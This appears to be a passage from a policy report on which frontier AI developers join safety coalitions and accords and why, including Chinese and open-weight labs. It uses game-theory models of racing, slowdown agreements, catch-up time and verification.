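The Alliance also campaigns against blanket restrictions on open models, which companies that keep their best models closed may not want to endorse. This can't fully explain who stayed out, because Meta did not join either, although it signed an open letter defending open models in July, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI*. The absent companies are also willing to work with Nvidia on security. Techzine lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alongside Nvidia, Microsoft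 and Amazon's cloud business as backers of Akrites, a Linux Foundation project that fixes flaws in widely used open-source software.

No Chinese AI developer in the table is a partner either, but the Alliance does not exclude Chinese companies as such, since the computer maker Lenovo is a partner. Nvidia's main argument for open models relies on a Chinese model. When attackers broke into Hugging Face in July, closed models blocked the analysis the company needed, so its defenders used Zhipu's GLM 5.2 instead. Anyone can run that model, so they could use it even though Zhipu does not belong to the Alliance.

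### The Seoul and Chinese commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to safety commitments. Each would publish a safety framework defining the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier developer on the first list of signatories to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the absence of the others a substantial limitation. The government added more companies in February 2025, and MLex (2025) reported a marked increase in Chinese names, including MiniMax. The government has not changed the list since then, so a company that quietly abandoned its promises would still appear on it.

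Most other Chinese developers signed domestic commitments instead. In December 2024, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body, published its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, signed by 17 companies. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* names DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent among the signatories and finds that the text closely follows the Seoul commitments. Zhipu signed both. The Chinese signatories also promise to share the results of frontier safety research with the public. Those results would help rivals whether or not they signed, so the promise gives them no reason to join.

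A revised version followed in July 2025. According to the Chinese security site Secrss, it added frontier risks and international cooperation, and the organisers planned to follow up with disclosure and testing. The wording is similar to Seoul's, so Chinese developers probably did not stay off the Seoul list because they objected to the promises. They may have preferred a domestic sponsor, or nobody may have asked them.

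Outsiders lose nothing under either set except some reputation. No company is known to have withdrawn or been turned away. Signing also reveals little about what a company does. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that all five American developers it assessed had published a safety framework. Anthropic and xAI said they had largely put theirs into practice, and OpenAI was still working on it. It was unclear how far Google DeepMind and Meta had put theirs into practice.

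### The EU code of practice

The European Union's code, published in July 2025, comes closest to giving signatories a benefit that others cannot get. Providers of general-purpose models must obey the EU's AI Act whether or not they sign. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a provider that follows the code has less paperwork and more legal certainty than one that proves compliance another way.

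In return, signatories take on up to 12 commitments, one on transparency, one on copyright and ten on safety and security. The safety and security commitments apply only to providers of the most powerful models, a group of 5 to 15 companies worldwide according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. A provider joins by submitting a form, and competitors have no veto.

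Meta refused to sign the EU Commission's AI code. It said the rules would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong approach to AI, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. xAI signed only the safety chapter. It described other parts of the Act and the code as harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions as too broad, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Signs EU AI Act’s Code of Practice on Safety*.

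Neither company complained about helping its competitors. Staying out is not free-riding in the usual sense, because the law's obligations bind them whether or not they sign. A provider should sign if the code requires less than it would otherwise have to do to satisfy the regulator. xAI apparently judged this to be true of the safety chapter but not the copyright chapter. Because the chapters were offered separately, it could commit to safety alone. It might not have signed a code that it had to accept in full.

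None of the five Chinese developers had signed by September 2026. The number of full signatories had dropped from about 26 at the start to 21, although some new ones had joined. Accexible, a small company, is among those no longer listed, but the large developers all remained. The Commission's list doesn't show whether a company withdrew or was removed for another reason.

### The White House accord

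On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Each company is to set up internal controls on its models and an internal team to check them, appoint an outside auditor, and form an independent board committee.

The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable. Under most of it, each company separately commits to the same measures, but the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Those meetings could grow into joint research. They could also give the six signatories early influence on the law, since the text suggests that the measures might become compulsory. Losing that influence may be the main disadvantage of not signing.

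The accord has no published rule for admitting others. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly proposed it at a state dinner and then drafted it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting, but neither company signed. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* gives no reason. The two companies might have declined, or the organisers might have wanted only certain signatures. The accord still had six signatories in late October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

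Meta rejected a European code that spells out how to comply with a binding law, then helped write an American accord that no court can enforce. Both choices would make sense if Meta mainly wants to avoid detailed obligations, though it may just prefer rules it helped write.

### Exclusion, free-riding or sorting?

The Forum is the coalition most likely to exclude firms, because its members are close rivals and can refuse applicants. Bloch's model, in which identical rivals pool all their know-how, gives a rough estimate of how many firms the Forum should contain, but the estimate depends on which developers count as part of the industry.

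| Firms counted | Predicted size of the larger coalition | Would six members gain from a seventh? |
|---|---|---|
| All thirteen developers | 10 | Yes, if the other firms stay separate |
| The eight American and European ones | 6 | No |

With eight firms, the model's prediction matches the Forum's membership exactly, and the two firms left over, xAI and Mistral, belong to the same rival body. The match is probably a coincidence, because the model assumes that each firm joins only one body and that members share everything they know. Microsoft and Amazon belong to both bodies, and the Forum's members share far less. With thirteen firms, the same model predicts that the Forum would welcome another member.

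xAI's absence from the Forum could have several causes. Its published safety framework and its largest models suggest that it could meet most of the conditions. It might have applied and failed, or decided that the free guidance was enough. It may also not want to work under a board of its competitors. Much the same goes for Mistral, although its models might have more trouble with the capability test.

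OpenAI and Anthropic turned down the Alliance, so exclusion cannot explain their absence. Free-riding could explain it, since both can use the Alliance's open tools without joining. But both companies back Akrites, even though its fixes to open-source software are also free to outsiders. Disagreement with the Alliance's campaign for open models therefore seems at least as likely an explanation.

Sorting by capability fits the accord fairly well, since its signatories include the leading American model developers, but it fits the Forum less well. The Forum has no Chinese members, even though Moonshot could probably pass a test that allows a developer to be a year behind. The Stack describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 as close to the frontier.

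In the table, membership differs more by nationality than by capability. Export controls and blacklists are now the main grievance that Chinese contacts raise about the United States, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, and they make private exchanges risky for both sides. Chinese developers do join bodies whose membership and work are open to everyone. Alibaba and Ant Group, for example, belong to the Agentic AI Foundation. This suggests they are willing to cooperate with American rivals in some settings, but it doesn't show whether they would accept the Forum's terms or whether the Forum would admit them.

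The Forum could settle part of this question by publishing how many companies have applied and how many it has refused. If no Chinese developer had ever applied, for instance, members would not yet have had a chance to act on their commercial motive to exclude one.

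## Would every frontier AI developer join, including Chinese and open-weight labs?

Some frontier AI developers would probably not join, and which ones stay out depends on what the coalition does. Members could share safety findings, pool research that makes models more capable, or agree to develop more slowly.

| Aim of the coalition | Rivalry over what members share or give up | Effect on outsiders | Closest earlier model |
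|---|---|---|---|
| Share safety findings | Weak for warnings and tests, stronger for methods that improve the product | They gain from safer rivals and from anything published | Public-good game |
| Pool capability research | Strong | They lose customers to stronger rivals | Know-how model of Bloch and Yi |
| Slow development | Strong | They face less risk and can win customers | Cartel, public-good game |

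### Sharing safety findings

A disaster at one lab could ruin the others, which gives each lab an interest in its rivals' safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the race takes 18 months and has a 75% probability of a catastrophe that destroys all three labs' stakes. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgments rather than measurements.

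Each lab causes a third of the danger. Suppose a new safety method halves the danger at any lab that uses it, and no lab changes its speed. The probability of catastrophe then falls to 69% if one lab uses the method, 60% if two do, and 50% if all three do. A coalition is therefore worth having even if one lab stays out.

Labs may use some of the extra safety to go faster, though. If sharing findings made safety research 25% more productive, the risk in Gan's model would fall from 75% to 63% at the original pace. But the labs would raise the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk would fall only to 66%.

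Chinese labs could join the public part of such a coalition, since several have already promised to publish their frontier safety research. Export rules on both sides make private exchanges harder.

Open-weight labs would be useful to a coalition but hard to include fully. They can act on a warning before they release a model, but they cannot fix copies already downloaded. If they build a confidential safeguard into a released model, outsiders can study it and look for ways to remove it. Other members might therefore share tests with an open-weight lab but withhold their newest defences.

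### The US-China dialogue

The American and Chinese governments have begun to cooperate on safety information themselves. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, both announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions, which differ mainly in that the White House writes "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

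The next exchange was due in November. That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in control, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, while there for Trump's third meeting of the year with Xi, but warned against illusions about the two countries' differences (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

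The incident channel still needs rules about what to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

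These topics don't require either government to give up an advantage. VOA reports that Trump has made clear he does not want to share the American lead in AI with China, and the experts it interviewed did not expect talks on technological cooperation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the September results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He thinks China is behind, but close enough to believe it can catch up.

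### Pooling capability research

A coalition that pools capability research gives outsiders the strongest reason to join and members the strongest reason to refuse them. In Heydari and colleagues' model, one unit of research by a firm with d partners lowers an outsider's output by (1 + d)/(n + 1), where n is the number of firms. If six of eight labs pooled their work, each would have five partners, and each unit of its research would lower an outsider's output six times as much as the same research by a lab working alone.

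An open-weight lab would probably be the first lab refused. By the earlier rule, members gain from a newcomer only if 2d exceeds rD, where d is now each member's saving, D is the newcomer's saving and r is rivalry. Members can already download and study the lab's models, so its entry would teach them relatively little. This makes d small, though not zero, because weights do not reveal all the data and methods behind a model. D would be large because the lab would learn everything the closed labs know, and its next release would pass some of this on to outsiders. To be admitted, the lab would need to offer something valuable that it had not published.

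A leader might also refuse to pool with anyone. Gan examines the extreme case in which every lab immediately publishes every capability finding. All labs then advance together, so none can get ahead and each takes full account of the danger its research adds. In the model, they slow down so much that the period lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the risk falls from 75% to 6%.

Gan assumes publication, but the same payoffs can show whether a leader would agree to it. The winner's prize is worth three times what each lab gets regardless of who wins, and under full publication each of the three labs has an equal chance of the prize. If the race takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk, even a lab certain to win would do better under full publication. If the risk is 25%, a lab would refuse full publication if its chance of winning the race were above about 46%. Whether the leader joins may therefore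 depend on both how far ahead it is and how dangerous it thinks the race is.

In practice, publication would probably slow the labs much less. Gan notes that delaying publication gives the publishing lab a head start, that labs can keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read whatever the others publish.

A smaller deal could also weaken the reason to rush. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), the first lab to deploy artificial general intelligence pays a cost I and gets a share 1 − S of its value V, and a follower gets S. The system is safe with probability π, and otherwise both labs lose D. Being first beats being second when

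V > I / [(1 − 2S)π]

but the first lab makes a profit only when

V > [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

With I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 100, if the follower gets 10%, a lab prefers to go first once V passes 15.6, but it loses money by doing so until V reaches 41.7. Between those values, it goes first at a loss because being second would be worse. If the follower gets 40%, both thresholds are 62.5, so this range disappears. The first threshold does not depend on D because the follower suffers the disaster too, so fear of a disaster does not by itself stop a lab from trying to be first.

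Such a deal needs only two labs, which would have to agree on how to share intellectual property and check each other. Two labs are also enough if the coalition is only meant to get ahead of its competitors, but ending the race through openness would require every serious competitor to join.

### Agreeing to slow down

Several American developers support slowing down in principle. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) summarizes Amodei's September proposal, which the heads of three rival developers backed, as a way to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI progress, a more modest request than an immediate slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh add that critics warn government intervention could mainly protect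 the companies already in the lead.

The White House accord that Zuckerberg reportedly drafted does not limit how fast labs develop AI. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, since each lab would still gain as much by going faster.

Gan's model also shows who would join an agreement that does limit speed. A lab that slows down cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, the share that is best for the three labs together. The table sets the value of what a lab keeps without winning the prize at 1. Gan reports the research shares and risks when none, one or all three labs slow down, and the other figures follow from the same equations.

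| Labs that slow | Research share of the others | Risk of catastrophe | Payoff of a lab that slows | Payoff of a lab that does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% | – | 0.48 |
| One | 35% | 57% | 0.38 | 1.01 |
| Two | About 4% | About 17% | 0.85 | 2.7 |
| Three | – | 6% | 1.59 | – |

No lab wants to slow alone, because its payoff would fall from 0.48 to 0.38. Two labs can each raise their payoff to 0.85 by slowing together. If either left, the other would do better to race again, so both have reason to stay. But the third lab gets 2.7 by staying out and only 1.59 by joining, and the first two would rather continue without it than go back to racing. The stable coalition therefore has two of the three labs, provided each can see whether the other complies.

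This two-lab coalition achieves most of the risk reduction because the third lab has nobody left to race and can slow down too. If only one lab slows, the other two still race each other. A slowdown by American labs that left out several Chinese developers might similarly leave those developers racing each other.

The result also depends on how high the risk is at full speed. If it is 25%, the two labs that slow down would each gain only about 4% compared with racing, so a small extra burden could stop them from joining.

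Fudenberg and Koh study a case in which two firms can change speed at any time and see each other's progress. Safety advances at a fixed rate g, where 1 is the firms' top speed, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm moves ahead of it. If the disaster rate above that level is constant, the firms earn more by staying level with safety than by racing when

disaster rate > (1 − g)(α − β)

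where α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit and β is how fast its rival's progress lowers it. If racing together would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year and safety moves at half their top speed, the disaster rate has to be above 5% a year.

Even then, each firm must believe that the other will hold back. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when risk is low, that racing and restraint are both possible when risk is intermediate, and that racing stops being an equilibrium when risk is high. Restraint becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that breaks the agreement can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

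In the model's equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader may pause and wait. A follower would therefore join a slowdown only after it had caught up.

The leader has commercial reasons to refuse such a wait. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Anthropic is also preparing to go public. Amodei says the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far companies in democracies can slow down, and he considers more ambitious global agreements unlikely.

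### How long could members slow before outsiders drew level?

If the leader stops, a follower usually needs longer than its current lag to catch up, because part of its progress comes from copying the leader and it has less to copy as the gap closes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up. Both numbers come from the AI Futures Project, which puts the lag at four to eight months.

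The time available is very sensitive to that lag. In a simple version of the model with constant speeds, the follower closes a fraction δ of the gap each month by copying and would otherwise stay L months behind. If the leader halts, the follower draws level after

−ln(1 − δL) / δ

months. The value of δ that gives 12 months for a six-month lag is about 0.133. With the same δ, other lags give the following:

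| Lag when the leader halts (months) | Months until the follower draws level |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 8.2 |
| 6 | 12.0 |

If the true lag of open-weight models is four months instead of six, members have less than half as much time. Comparing released models could give the wrong lag, because labs on both sides may have better unreleased models. Members also have less time if the follower copies less and does more of its own research, but in this version their time never falls below the lag.

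Growing computing power shortens the catch-up time further. In Gan's full model, the follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause but 5.7 months once both sides have paused for two years. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months at the start of the pause, even if it was six months behind.

Members could keep their lead longer by slowing capability research instead of stopping it. In Gan's example, the leader stays ahead if it uses at least 0.86% of its computing power for this research, compared with 50% at full speed. But the best share for three labs with no outside rival was 0.06%, which is below that minimum. An American coalition that slowed to 0.06% would eventually lose its lead to a Chinese follower that did not.

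A short pause might still reduce the risk if the follower doesn't join. Gan puts the global risk at 80% if both countries race, 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both do. If both pause for 24 months, the risk falls to 7%, but a leader that paused alone for that long would be overtaken. These figures assume that the first country to finish can also end the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, the risk is 79% even if both pause for 24 months.

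Open-weight labs make a long slowdown harder because any developer can build on a model that a single holdout releases, including developers that could not have trained it themselves. An open-weight lab that joined would have to delay the releases that attract its users. It might agree more easily to a limit on the capability of new releases than to a ban on all of them. Open-weight progress would probably slow somewhat even if no open-weight lab joined, because much of what followers release depends on copying the leaders.

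### What could bring in the holdouts?

A participation threshold would help bring in the second lab in the earlier example but not the third. The first two labs gain from slowing even without the third, so the third would not believe their threat to resume the race if it stayed out.

The other two labs could instead compensate the third for joining. It needs at least 1.1 to give up its position outside, and they would together gain about 1.5 if it joined. The compensation could be access to customers, older models or chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States slows down under Chinese inspection, and China may also receive the previous generation of models or a share of the economic gains.

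Offering a follower extra chips to join would help it do more of its own research and catch up sooner. Offering access to a foreign market would help it less directly, through revenue it could spend on chips. As in the public-good game, paying one lab to join also gives the others a reason to hold out.

Verification addresses the fear that a rival will advance in secret. In Gan's example each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances without being caught in time. A country caught in time gets 1.0, because the other side resumes the race. Cheating stops paying once the chance of being caught in time reaches

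(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 32%

If inspectors have 12 months to catch a country that cheats, the necessary monitoring costs each country about 0.86, less than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation. As computing power grows, a cheating country can catch up faster, so inspectors have less time and monitoring must become more intensive. After 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the price of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

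Gan made up the national payoffs, so these dates are only illustrative. With a 32% chance of detection, a country that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three. Even with good monitoring, both countries may race if each expects the other to.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification can make an agreement more stable if it works almost in real time, because a country that defects then has little time to build a lead. Rivals have agreed to intrusive inspection before. *Who Can Say No?* points out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. But those inspectors could recognise a missile by sight, and it may be harder to tell from outside a data centre whether it is training a more capable model or serving customers.

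Governments could also join on behalf of their companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition of states led by the United States and China, with few parties making decisions so that it can respond quickly. All of the thirteen developers compared earlier except Mistral are American or Chinese. The two governments could therefore bind twelve of them without persuading each company separately, and an open-weight lab could not stay out because it disliked the terms.

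The governments could still leave. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) observes that no outside mechanism can hold a sovereign state to an agreement it wants to leave. The paper suggests that software agents, by contrast, could deposit money that they would lose if they quit. Companies might do the same under a contract, if competition law allowed the agreement, but the deposit would have to be enormous to deter a lab that expected to win the race from leaving.
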